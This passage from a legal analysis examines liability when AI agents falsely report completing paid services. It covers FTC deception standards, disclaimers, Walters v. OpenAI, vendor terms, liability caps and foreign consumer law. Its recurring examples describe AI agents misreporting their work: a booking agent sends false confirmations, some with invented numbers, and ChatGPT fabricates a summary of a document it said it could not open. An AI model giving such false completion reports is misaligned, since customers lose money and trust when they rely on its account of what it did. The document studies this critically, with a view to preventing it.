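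A lawyer for the site could also argue that the legal test is what reasonable people do, and that most people are careless. In the earlier example, the site's agent sent 9,500 confirmations, of which 300 were false. If every customer spent ten minutes phoning the hotel, the calls would take about 1,580 hours in total, or more than five hours for each false confirmation found. The site could find the same 300 by having its software look for a booking number in each hotel's reply. It seems odd to call a customer unreasonable for leaving that job to the company she paid to do it. The tribunal in *Moffatt* took a similar view of an airline passenger who trusted one part of a website without checking another.

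Some customers can't check at all. The couple buying a house, for example, can't see inside the drains.

The companies in Cyberspace.com relied on a version of the second premise when they asked the court to require proof that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury. The Ninth Circuit refused because that requirement belongs to the separate test for unfairness. The traveller's ability to phone the hotel may still affect a judgment about how a reasonable person would read the message, but it is not a defence by itself.

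The third premise is closest to the truth. A traveller who phones the hotel that afternoon learns that she has no room and can book another. But the FTC asks whether a message was likely to mislead, and her call does not change what the same words conveyed to the other 299 people. The companies in Cyberspace.com had a toll-free number for refunds, and the court held that this did not affect whether they had broken the law.

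### The disclosure standard in the 2026 proposal

The grey line warning that the AI can make mistakes would probably not meet the standard for disclosures in the FTC's July 2026 proposal on AI accuracy. Under the proposal, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) summarises it, a company can't rely on a disclaimer buried in its terms of service, and a single disclosure that later appears only in fine print is unlikely to be enough. The disclaimer must be prominent and unambiguous enough to change the impression a consumer would otherwise form. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) adds that it must overcome the expectations created by the company's broader marketing.

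The disclosure must also be more visible and persistent the further a system departs from what users would expect. A traveller would be very surprised to learn that a booking agent's confirmation did not mean the hotel had given her a room, so the site would need something close to a plainly visible notice beside each confirmation that the hotel has not confirmed the booking.

The FTC wrote the passage about companies that secretly steer their systems towards aims of their own. Such a company knows in advance what it has to disclose, because it chose the aim. A travel site can't know in advance which bookings will fail, so its notice has to be general. The site could also cite the proposal's more lenient footnote on hallucinations, and a sentence quoted by Sayyed in which the FTC accepts that AI systems "purport to only strive for, rather than guarantee, complete accuracy." The site would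 argue that if the FTC thinks users already know this, the grey line merely reminds them.

These points show that the proposal does not require a travel site to warn users about hallucinations. They are less helpful to a site that wants to use its warning as a defence. If the site argues that the grey line corrected a false confirmation, someone must decide whether the line could have corrected it, and the FTC took its answer from cases that did not involve steering or AI. Sayyed, who criticises much of the proposal, considers this part faithful to the agency's 1983 policy and to decisions including *Removatron*. The timing problem also ends when the hotel's error message arrives, because the site's software can then produce a specific notice.

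The standard would therefore probably apply to a false completion report even if the FTC never adopted the proposal. That matters because a policy statement is the agency's least binding tool, as the law firm BCLP notes in *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026).

Sayyed argues that under the First Amendment, the government may tie a company's liability to disclosures of purely factual and uncontroversial information, but may not make the company adopt a contested description of its own design choices. This objection would matter more for steering, where companies could argue for years about whether a model is "ideological", than for bookings, where a warning such as "The hotel has not confirmed this room" states a fact about one reservation.

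### Walters v. OpenAI

The best authority for vendors is a defamation case from Georgia. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was researching a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights organisation, the Second Amendment Foundation. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but after he tried repeatedly, it produced a summary anyway. This summary said the foundation had accused a radio host named Mark Walters of embezzling its money. The lawsuit involved neither embezzlement nor Walters, and Walters sued OpenAI.

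In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds that Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out. On the first, which matters most here, the court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the output as describing actual facts, as Georgia defamation law requires. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and he had received "repeated disclaimers warning that mistaken output was a real possibility," according to the order quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. The court also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, and Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage.

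All three of the travel site's premises were true of Riehl. OpenAI had warned him, he checked, and within an hour and a half he knew that the summary was false. But he already had a copy of the complaint and a press release about the case, and he sat on the foundation's board. The traveller can check only by contacting the hotel. ChatGPT had also just told Riehl that it could not read the document it was about to summarise, which is a much better warning than a general disclaimer. The travel site would have a far stronger defence if it had similarly told the traveller that the agent could not reach the hotel's system.

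Defamation law protects the reputation of the person a statement is about, while deception law protects the people who receive the statement. The court in Walters v. OpenAI therefore had to ask how the statement made Walters look to the one person who read it. Under deception law, a message can be deceptive even if a particularly well-informed customer would not have been misled.

Defamation law and consumer protection law also treat fault differently. Walters had to prove at least negligence, and because the court considered him a public figure, he also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was. He argued that releasing ChatGPT at all was negligent because it was known to invent things. The court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it was. The FTC does not have to prove negligence to establish deception.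 Even if the traveller had to prove it, she could point out that ordinary booking software waits for the hotel's reply, whereas Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done.

Warnings can help a company defend against a negligence claim. The Georgia court counted OpenAI's disclosures as evidence against negligence, much as the Hangzhou court did for a Chinese chatbot company. But warnings can also be used against the company. Before the ruling, Walters argued that OpenAI's emphasis on its warnings proved that it knew it was circulating false information, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. The argument failed on the facts of his case, but it might do better under a state consumer statute that covers statements a company had reason to know were false.

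Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Goldman thinks the case was so weak that it offers limited insight, but he also observes that defamation suits of this kind are over if such disclaimers are enough to defeat them. Shortly before the ruling, Clare Norins of the University of Georgia law school told The Wall Street Journal, in *Activist Robby Starbuck Sues Meta Over AI Answers About Him* (2025), that a disclaimer is "not an insurance policy against being sued for defamation." Tedone (2026), in *AI, One Year On*, an English lawyer's look back at the case, expects warnings to carry less weight as people come to trust AI more. That seems especially likely for agents that people pay to complete errands, since paying for an agent makes little sense if you can't trust its reports.

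AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) welcomes the result but says that if a newspaper printed ChatGPT's false statement, the person defamed would have a better chance against the newspaper than against OpenAI. A travel site that sends a customer a model's output as its own booking confirmation is in a similar position to that newspaper.

Another case may produce a ruling on general warnings. A business owner has sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco over allegedly faulty legal guidance from ChatGPT. A commentator quoted in Schrager's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* expects the court to consider whether there were warnings such as "AIs make mistakes" and, if so, whether they were sufficient.

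### How hotel customers react to disclosure

Courts and regulators mostly reason about what customers would believe. A study led by Babak Taheri at Texas A&M University offers some evidence about hotel chatbots, although it measured feelings and intentions instead of beliefs. The study surveyed 340 adults in the United Kingdom who had used chatbots to book hotels. It examined how three faults (inaccuracy, a lack of credibility and intrusiveness) related to a sense of "creepiness", and how that feeling related to what customers did next.

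All three faults made users more uncomfortable. Inaccuracy had the strongest effect, more than four times that of low credibility in the researchers' statistical model. According to Texas A&M's *Research finds hotel booking chatbots can 'creep out' customers*, the discomfort reduced users' willingness to keep talking to the chatbot by nearly 38% and nearly doubled their likelihood of delaying or abandoning a booking.

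The same study found that when a chatbot identified itself as AI at the start of a conversation, inaccurate answers caused users less discomfort, because they were more likely to put mistakes down to the limits of AI than to deliberate deception. But the disclosure increased the discomfort caused by low credibility, since users who knew they were dealing with a machine became more sensitive to signs of deception.

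The first result gives vendors a commercial reason to disclose, but it doesn't protect the traveller. It suggests she would be more forgiving once she discovered the error, but it doesn't suggest she would discover it any sooner. A forgiving customer may also be less likely to complain, which would leave a regulator with even less information than it has now. The second result suggests this forgiveness has limits. An invented confirmation number looks much more like a lie than a wrong room rate does, so a customer who knew she was dealing with AI might react to it more angrily.

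This evidence bears only indirectly on the grey "AI can make mistakes" line, because "I'm your AI assistant" identifies the AI without warning about its reliability, and participants were not asked whether they believed a false confirmation. Texas A&M reports that the researchers recommended side-by-side experiments to find the clearest way to give customers important information.

A travel site could run such an experiment cheaply by showing volunteers a mock confirmation with the grey line, without pointing the line out, and asking whether they would travel to the hotel that night without doing anything else. In *Firestone Tire & Rubber v. FTC* (1973), a federal appeals court thought it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advertisement had misled 10% or 15% of the buying public. By that measure, the grey line would help the site only if it stopped roughly nine in ten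 readers from believing the sentence above it.

### Four notices for one failed booking

The table ranks, from weakest to strongest, four of the ways the travel site can tell the traveller that something may have gone wrong. It assumes that the hotel's system has returned an error.

| Notice | Who receives it | What the traveller probably believes |
|---|---|---|
| A clause in the terms of use | Every customer, though few read it | She has a room |
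| A footer reading "AI can make mistakes" | Every customer, on every message | She has a room |
| "Requested, not yet confirmed" | Customers whose hotel has sent no booking number | She does not have a room yet |
| A report that shows the hotel's own confirmation | Only customers whose hotel has sent one | Without it, she has no confirmed room |

The clause comes last because she probably never saw it, and the FTC's proposal rules out this kind of disclosure by name. The footer is somewhat better, since she may at least notice it. It still tells her nothing about her own booking, because the site attaches it to true and false confirmations alike. Of the 9,500 people who received a confirmation, 300 had no room, so before reading the footer a traveller's chance of being one of them is 300/9,500, or about 3.2%. All 9,500 messages carry the footer, so after reading it her chance is

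P(no room | footer) = 300/9,500 ≈ 3.2%.

At most, the footer might correct a traveller's assumption that the agent never makes mistakes, but she still could not tell whether to look for another hotel.

"Requested, not yet confirmed" works because, once the hotels have replied, the site shows it to the 300 people without a booking and not to the 9,200 with one. It also replaces the false claim instead of contradicting it, which avoids the problem in *Removatron*. A traveller who reads it knows to wait before cancelling her other reservation, and she knows what to ask if she calls.

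A cautious lawyer might suggest leaving "not yet confirmed" on every booking, including those the hotels have accepted. The notice would then carry no more information than the footer, and customers would learn to ignore it. The notice also becomes misleading once a hotel has rejected the booking, because "not yet" suggests that a room may still be coming. The site should then tell the customer that the request failed and return her money.

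Showing the hotel's own confirmation is the strongest of the four because the traveller no longer has to rely on the agent's report. She gets a number that the hotel will recognise, and she can check it with one call. If the hotel sends no number, the space on her screen stays empty and she can see that something is missing. This works only if ordinary software supplies the number rather than the language model, because a false report with an invented number is more likely to mislead her than one without.

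The same approach suits the licence check, where the platform could show the electrician's entry in the register and the date of the search. It is harder to apply to the home inspection, because there is no hotel or public register to check with. The vendor could attach the inspector's photographs of the roof, each with its time and location, and leave the line marked "not inspected" if there were none. The couple might not be able to judge the tiles from a photograph, but they would notice if the roof photographs were missing.

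## Contract terms that exclude or limit liability

An exclusion term only limits what the company owes a traveller after she has relied on a room she does not have. A notice such as "Requested, not yet confirmed" can stop her from relying on it.

Suppose the traveller who pays $30 a month for an assistant asks its vendor for $650, made up of the $400 it charged for a nonexistent room and the extra $250 she spent on a replacement. The vendor replies that its terms of use limit its liability to $100 and require her to take her claim to a private arbitrator. Those terms could defeat some claims in the United States, but they are a much weaker defence in the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia, and they do not bind a regulator.

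### What users agree to

Most vendors disclaim any warranty of accuracy. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective 1 January 2026 for users outside Europe, offer its services "as is" and do not promise that they will be accurate. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective 8 October 2025 in the United States, deal with agents more directly. They define "Actions" as things Anthropic's software does for the user, and warn that these "may not be error free or operate as you intended."

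Both companies also require users to check the results. OpenAI's users must evaluate output for accuracy before using it, and Anthropic's should not rely on outputs or actions "without independently confirming their accuracy." OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, also make users responsible for supervising an agent and for what it does on their behalf. Users must monitor their accounts and promptly raise payment errors with their bank or payment provider.

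The rule on responsibility for actions fits an unauthorised purchase better than a false completion report. An agent that writes "Your room is booked" after an error message has booked nothing on the traveller's behalf, so the vendor would have to rely on the traveller's general duty to check. The rule on payment errors helps the traveller, because a card dispute is the quickest way to recover the $400.

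OpenAI's terms prohibit users from relying on output about a person to make decisions that could affect that person legally or materially, such as decisions about jobs or housing. If the homeowner asked ChatGPT whether an electrician was licensed and turned him away because of the answer, she might be breaking the terms without realizing it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both set low caps on their liability to users. OpenAI excludes indirect and consequential losses and limits its total liability to the greater of $100 and the amount the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's US terms also exclude direct losses, as far as the law allows, and set the cap at $100 or six months' fees.

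An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. OpenAI asks for one only from businesses, but Anthropic asks every US user to cover claims related to their use of its services. If a restaurant sued Anthropic over many fake reservations, the user whose agent made them might have to pay the legal bill. Read literally, the clause could require a traveller to repay damages she had won from Anthropic, though courts often interpret indemnities as covering only claims by third parties.

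The companies differ most over where customers can sue. OpenAI requires arbitration and prohibits class actions, in which one customer sues on behalf of many. Users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account and still take individual claims to a small claims court. Anthropic's US terms send disputes to the courts in San Francisco and contain neither an arbitration clause nor a class action waiver. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 12 October for the chatbot Grok, name the courts of two Texas counties and include a class action waiver. If the choice of court is unenforceable, the dispute goes to arbitration.

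The terms of Instinct, an assistant that people text, apparently go further. Zeeb (2026) reports in *Official Instinct Breakdown (2026)*, published by the rival assistant Vellum, that they appoint the service as the user's agent, make the user responsible for the consequences, and require arbitration with a class action waiver. Captain Compliance's *Instinct’s AI Assistant Can Book the Table — and Keep the Inbox* describes screenshots of terms that let the assistant enter "agreements, commitments, or transactions" that bind the user. Instinct's own *Privacy Policy* (2026), revised on 26 August, describes an autonomous assistant that acts on the user's behalf.

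That appointment could work against the vendor. Under US law, an agent owes the person it represents reasonable care and must pass on information that person would want. A vendor that claims the power to bind the traveller to a hotel booking would find it hard to deny a duty to tell her truthfully whether the hotel had accepted it.

### What the cap leaves

If the traveller's vendor used OpenAI's formula, a customer who had paid $30 a month for a year could recover at most $360. Under Anthropic's formula, the limit would be $180. A new subscriber could recover no more than $100 under either formula. None of these amounts would cover a $650 loss.

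She could argue that the $400 for the room also counts as money she paid for the service, which would raise the first cap to $760. That argument fits OpenAI's wording better than Anthropic's, which counts only payments for access to or use of its services. Even if it succeeded, the vendor could call the extra $250 a consequential loss and refuse to pay it.

The couple with the false inspection report would fare worse, because a cap equal to their $450 fee would cover 2.5% of an $18,000 roof repair.

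Vendors can reasonably argue for liability caps because a company that charges $30 a month can't know whether a missing room will mean a bad night for its customer or the loss of a million-dollar contract, and it can't price the subscription as if every trip risked the larger loss. But that argument doesn't justify keeping $400 for a room the company never booked.

### Regulators and card issuers

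A vendor's terms do not bind regulators, who never agreed to them. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), an employee had agreed to arbitrate disputes with his employer. The US Supreme Court held that the EEOC, a federal agency, could still sue the employer and seek money for him because the agency had not agreed to arbitrate. The same reasoning would let the FTC or a state attorney general disregard a travel site's arbitration clause and $100 liability cap, though the limits on the FTC's own power to obtain refunds would still apply.

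The traveller's card issuer is not a party to her contract with the vendor either. Even if that contract includes the term "All payments are non-refundable", she keeps her right under Regulation Z to dispute a charge for a service she never received.

### Fraud, statutes and broken promises in the United States

California law governs both OpenAI's and Anthropic's US terms. Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code prevents a contract from exempting anyone from responsibility for their own fraud, for wilful injury to another person or their property, or for breaking the law, whether wilfully or negligently. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that the section also prevents a company from capping damages for wilful injury, but that companies may still limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract.

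The cap's effect therefore depends on which claim the traveller brings. It would not limit the vendor's liability for fraud, but an isolated hallucination would rarely amount to fraud. If she sues only because the vendor broke its promise to book a room, she has much less to prove, but the court may well enforce the cap. She could still ask the court to reject it as unconscionable, meaning that the vendor imposed a very one-sided term on a customer with no real choice.

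Her best claim is probably under California's statutory list of deceptive practices, which includes falsely claiming to have supplied what the customer was buying. Section 1751 of the Civil Code voids any waiver of the rights in that statute, so the vendor could not use its contract terms to limit them. The vendor could still raise the statute's defence for genuine errors.

Anthropic also asks US users to waive claims under the laws of other jurisdictions. A Texan who accepted this would appear to give up her rights under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act. But a waiver of that act is valid only if the customer signed it, had her own lawyer and was not in a much weaker bargaining position. Someone who opened an account online is unlikely to meet these conditions. She and Anthropic might first have to argue over which state's law determines whether the waiver is valid.

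Including an excessive clause can also break the law in itself. California's list of deceptive practices includes misrepresenting the rights or remedies a transaction involves and putting an unconscionable provision in a contract. Vendors try to avoid this with phrases such as "to the fullest extent permissible under applicable law." Such a phrase may keep the clause lawful, but the customer still has to work out what her rights are.

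### A valid claim with no practical forum

An arbitration clause leaves the customer's rights in place but changes where and how she can enforce them. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Concepcions had signed up for a phone service advertised with free phones, and AT&T charged them $30.22 in sales tax. They brought a class action, although their contract required individual arbitration. At the time, California's courts refused to enforce many class-action waivers when a company had allegedly cheated large numbers of people out of small sums. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Federal Arbitration Act overrode California's rule.

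Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that class proceedings would make arbitration slower and more formal. AT&T's clause was fairly generous, promising at least $7,500 to a customer who won more in arbitration than the company's last offer. Justice Breyer, in dissent, asked what rational lawyer would take a case for the possible fees from a $30.22 claim.

The same question applies to the $25 licence check. If a platform sent 2,000 false verifications, its customers would lose $50,000 in total. If one customer in a hundred arbitrated and won, the platform would repay $500. Small claims court is little better for the homeowner, since the filing fee in California starts at $30, though a homeowner who wins can normally recover it. The traveller has more reason to file a claim for $650.

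Some lawyers have responded to class action waivers by filing thousands of individual arbitration demands at once, which can leave the company with very large fees. Amazon dropped its arbitration requirement in 2021 after receiving about 75,000 demands. It has reintroduced a clause meant to prevent class actions, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's New User Agreement Seeks to Curb Class-Action Suits* (2026). OpenAI's terms prepare for the same tactic by having the arbitration company group similar claims when the same lawyers bring 25 or more within 90 days. Each batch holds up to 50 claims and has one arbitrator and one set of fees.

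A customer can also deny that she ever agreed to the clause. In *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*, Goldman (2026) recalls that the company behind Grok lost an earlier case brought by a user named Skaggs over whether its terms of service had formed a contract. He also discusses *Rose v. SpaceXAI*, in which the company invoked its arbitration clause against consumers who accuse it of tricking them into automatically renewing subscriptions. A vendor whose users mostly reach it by text message may have a similar problem if it can't show when each user saw and accepted its terms.

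SpaceXSI's current clause is open to another objection because it sends disputes to court first. *Concepcion* protects class action waivers that are part of an arbitration agreement, but while a case stays in court, the federal act does not protect the waiver, and state law decides whether it is valid. However, if a Californian persuades a judge to reject the Texas courts, the clause sends her to arbitration, and she might lose her class action as a result.

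### Consumers in the United Kingdom and the European Union

Under section 57 of the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a vendor cannot exclude its duty to use reasonable care and skill, or its responsibility for statements about the service that became part of the contract. It may cap its liability, but the cap cannot prevent the customer from recovering the price in an appropriate case. For example, a £100 cap would not bind a British traveller who paid £400 for a nonexistent room.

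A £400 cap would pass that part of the test, leaving the extra £250 she spent on a replacement in dispute. Under section 62, an unfair term does not bind the consumer. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. A court would probably scrutinise a cap more closely if it excluded an obvious loss, such as the cost of another room, than if it excluded the loss of a business deal.

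A UK vendor also can't force consumers to arbitrate small claims, because the Arbitration Act 1996 treats an arbitration clause in a consumer contract as unfair when the claim is for £5,000 or less. That limit covers the claims over the booking and the licence check, though not the claim over the couple's roof.

The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive (1993) applies nearly the same test as section 62 to terms that the consumer did not individually negotiate. Its list of terms that may be unfair includes inappropriate limits on the consumer's rights when a seller performs badly or not at all, and clauses that hinder legal action by requiring certain kinds of arbitration. The EU Court of Justice held in *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012) that a national court must drop an unfair term and may not rewrite it. If a court finds a vendor's €100 cap unfair, it cannot replace it with a fairer one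 of €500, so the vendor would have no contractual cap.

The vendor might try to avoid the fairness test by defining its product narrowly, for example as "software that attempts bookings." Both the UK act and the directive exempt a contract's main subject matter from the test if the wording is plain, and the UK act also requires it to be prominent. But a British vendor whose home page says "We book your hotels" could still be held to that promise if the customer relied on it, because section 57 does not let the vendor exclude it.

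Anthropic's terms illustrate the effect of these laws. The European edition of its *Consumer Terms of Service* dated 28 September 2025 kept the cap of six months' fees, with a minimum of €100 instead of $100. But Anthropic accepted responsibility for foreseeable losses and did not limit its liability for fraud or for the customer's right to services that are "of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described." The terms also let consumers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland sue in their local courts and did not require them to indemnify Anthropic. An updated European edition took effect ten days later.

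### Consumers in Australia

Section 64 of the Australian Consumer Law voids any term that excludes, restricts or modifies the consumer guarantees, including the guarantee of due care and skill. Neither a disclaimer of accuracy nor a $100 cap can reduce what the traveller recovers for a breach of that guarantee.

Section 64A makes an exception for services that people do not ordinarily buy for personal or household use. A vendor of such a service may limit its liability to supplying the service again or paying someone else to supply it, unless relying on the limit would be unfair or unreasonable. Suppose a small manufacturer pays for a freight agent, which falsely reports that it has booked a truck. The vendor may only have to offer another booking. It could not limit its liability to the traveller in this way, because people ordinarily book hotel rooms for personal use.

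Since 9 November 2023, courts have been able to penalise a business that uses an unfair term in a standard contract with a consumer or small business. Before then, they could declare the term void but could not penalise the business for including it. That may not have been enough to deter businesses, because a void clause can still be profitable if most customers believe it and don't pursue their claims. For a company, the maximum penalty is the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit it gained, or, if a court can't determine the benefit, 30% of its adjusted turnover during the breach.

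A vendor can also break the law by misstating a customer's rights. Section 29(1)(m) prohibits false or misleading statements about the existence, exclusion or effect of a guarantee, right or remedy. In 2016, a federal court fined Valve, the US company behind the games store Steam, A$3 million over terms and statements that told Australians they had no right to refunds. Valve had chosen Washington State law for its contracts, but the court still applied the Australian guarantees. A vendor that writes "no refunds for failed bookings" in its terms would run much the same risk.

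Class action waivers can also be unenforceable. In *Karpik v. Carnival* (2023), a case about a COVID-19 outbreak on a cruise ship, Australia's High Court held that a waiver in a passenger's contract was an unfair term and therefore void.

### How vendors and deployers divide the loss

Courts enforce the same clauses more readily between businesses, because most of the statutes above protect only consumers and courts assume that a company can read a contract, negotiate it, buy insurance or choose another supplier. In *Food Safety Net Services v. Eco Safe Systems* (2012), a California appeals court enforced a limit on liability against a company that accused a laboratory of testing its disinfection equipment badly. The courts' assumption is less realistic for a five-person letting agency that clicks "accept" on a large vendor's standard terms. Australia's rules on unfair terms protect such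 an agency because they cover businesses with fewer than 100 employees or an annual turnover below A$10 million. In the UK, many exclusions in a vendor's standard terms must be reasonable even when the customer is a business.

These contracts matter because the deployer usually has to pay its customers first. Suppose a travel site rents its agent from a vendor for $1,000 a month, and the agent sends 300 false confirmations. Besides refunds, the site pays each traveller $250 for a replacement room, or $75,000 in total. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at 12 months' fees, the site recovers $12,000 and bears the other $63,000. A 12-month cap is not unusual. OpenAI's business customers can recover at most what they paid in the past year and must arbitrate disputes, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-written summary.

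A travel site could ask its AI vendor for an indemnity covering customers' claims over false confirmations, with a higher liability cap than the rest of the contract. A standard indemnity may not cover these claims. The output indemnities in OpenAI's service terms, for example, cover claims that output infringes someone's intellectual property, so they don't help when the output falsely confirms a hotel booking. Any indemnity is worth only as much as the vendor can pay, so the site should also ask about the vendor's insurance.

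A warranty about how the agent works may be easier to obtain than one about accuracy. No sensible vendor will promise that a language model never makes mistakes, but a vendor could promise that the agent will not send a confirmation until the hotel's system has returned a booking number. If a traveller then receives a false confirmation, the site only has to show that the system had not returned a number to prove a breach.

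To prove this, the site needs the execution log. Morgan Lewis notes that the hotel, the platform and the AI vendor may each have a plausible explanation for an error, and suggests settling in advance whether the companies keep transaction logs for disputes. OpenAI's terms allow administrators of its Enterprise plan to see logs of their staff's use, but a deployer should check that its own contract covers each reply from an outside system. It should also check how long the vendor keeps the records. If a traveller books in March for a stay in December, a log that the vendor deletes after 90 days will be gone six months before she arrives.

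The contract should also name the company that has to help the customer on the night a problem occurs. Morgan Lewis notes that a liability cap does not determine who takes the customer's call.

### Five clauses against five claimants

The table covers cases in which an AI agent falsely reports that it completed a paid service and the vendor wrote its own standard terms. "Fails" means the clause would probably not defeat or reduce the claim.

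| Clause | Regulator | US consumer | UK or EU consumer | Australian consumer | Business customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warranty of accuracy | Fails: the regulator enforces the law, not the contract | Depends: it may defeat a warranty claim, but not fraud or a California statutory claim | Fails: the vendor cannot contract out of reasonable care in the UK, and a blanket exclusion is probably unfair in the EU | Fails: section 64 voids it | Holds: courts usually let businesses allocate this risk, except for fraud |
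| Duty to verify | Fails: a false message can still mislead | Depends: it may weaken a negligence claim if she could easily have checked | Fails: the vendor cannot make the customer do its job for it | Depends: the guarantee of care survives, but she may find it harder to show that she reasonably relied on the vendor's skill | Depends: the business needs the log to check anything |
| Cap on damages | Fails: it does not limit penalties or refunds that a regulator obtains | Depends: it may hold for a broken promise, but not for fraud | Depends: a UK cap below the price fails, and higher caps must be fair | Fails: section 64A does not cover household services | Holds: unless there was fraud, or local law makes the cap unfair or unreasonable |
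| Indemnity | Fails: the vendor still answers to the regulator | Depends: it may cover an outsider's claim, but probably not her own | Depends: a broad one is likely to be unfair | Depends: a broad one is likely to be unfair and could bring a penalty | Holds: but only for the kinds of claim it names |
| Arbitration and class action waiver | Fails: the regulator never agreed to arbitrate | Holds: *Concepcion* protects it if she accepted the terms | Depends: it fails for UK claims up to £5,000, and otherwise must be fair | Depends: the High Court has struck down a class action waiver, and arbitration must be fair | Holds: courts routinely enforce arbitration between companies |
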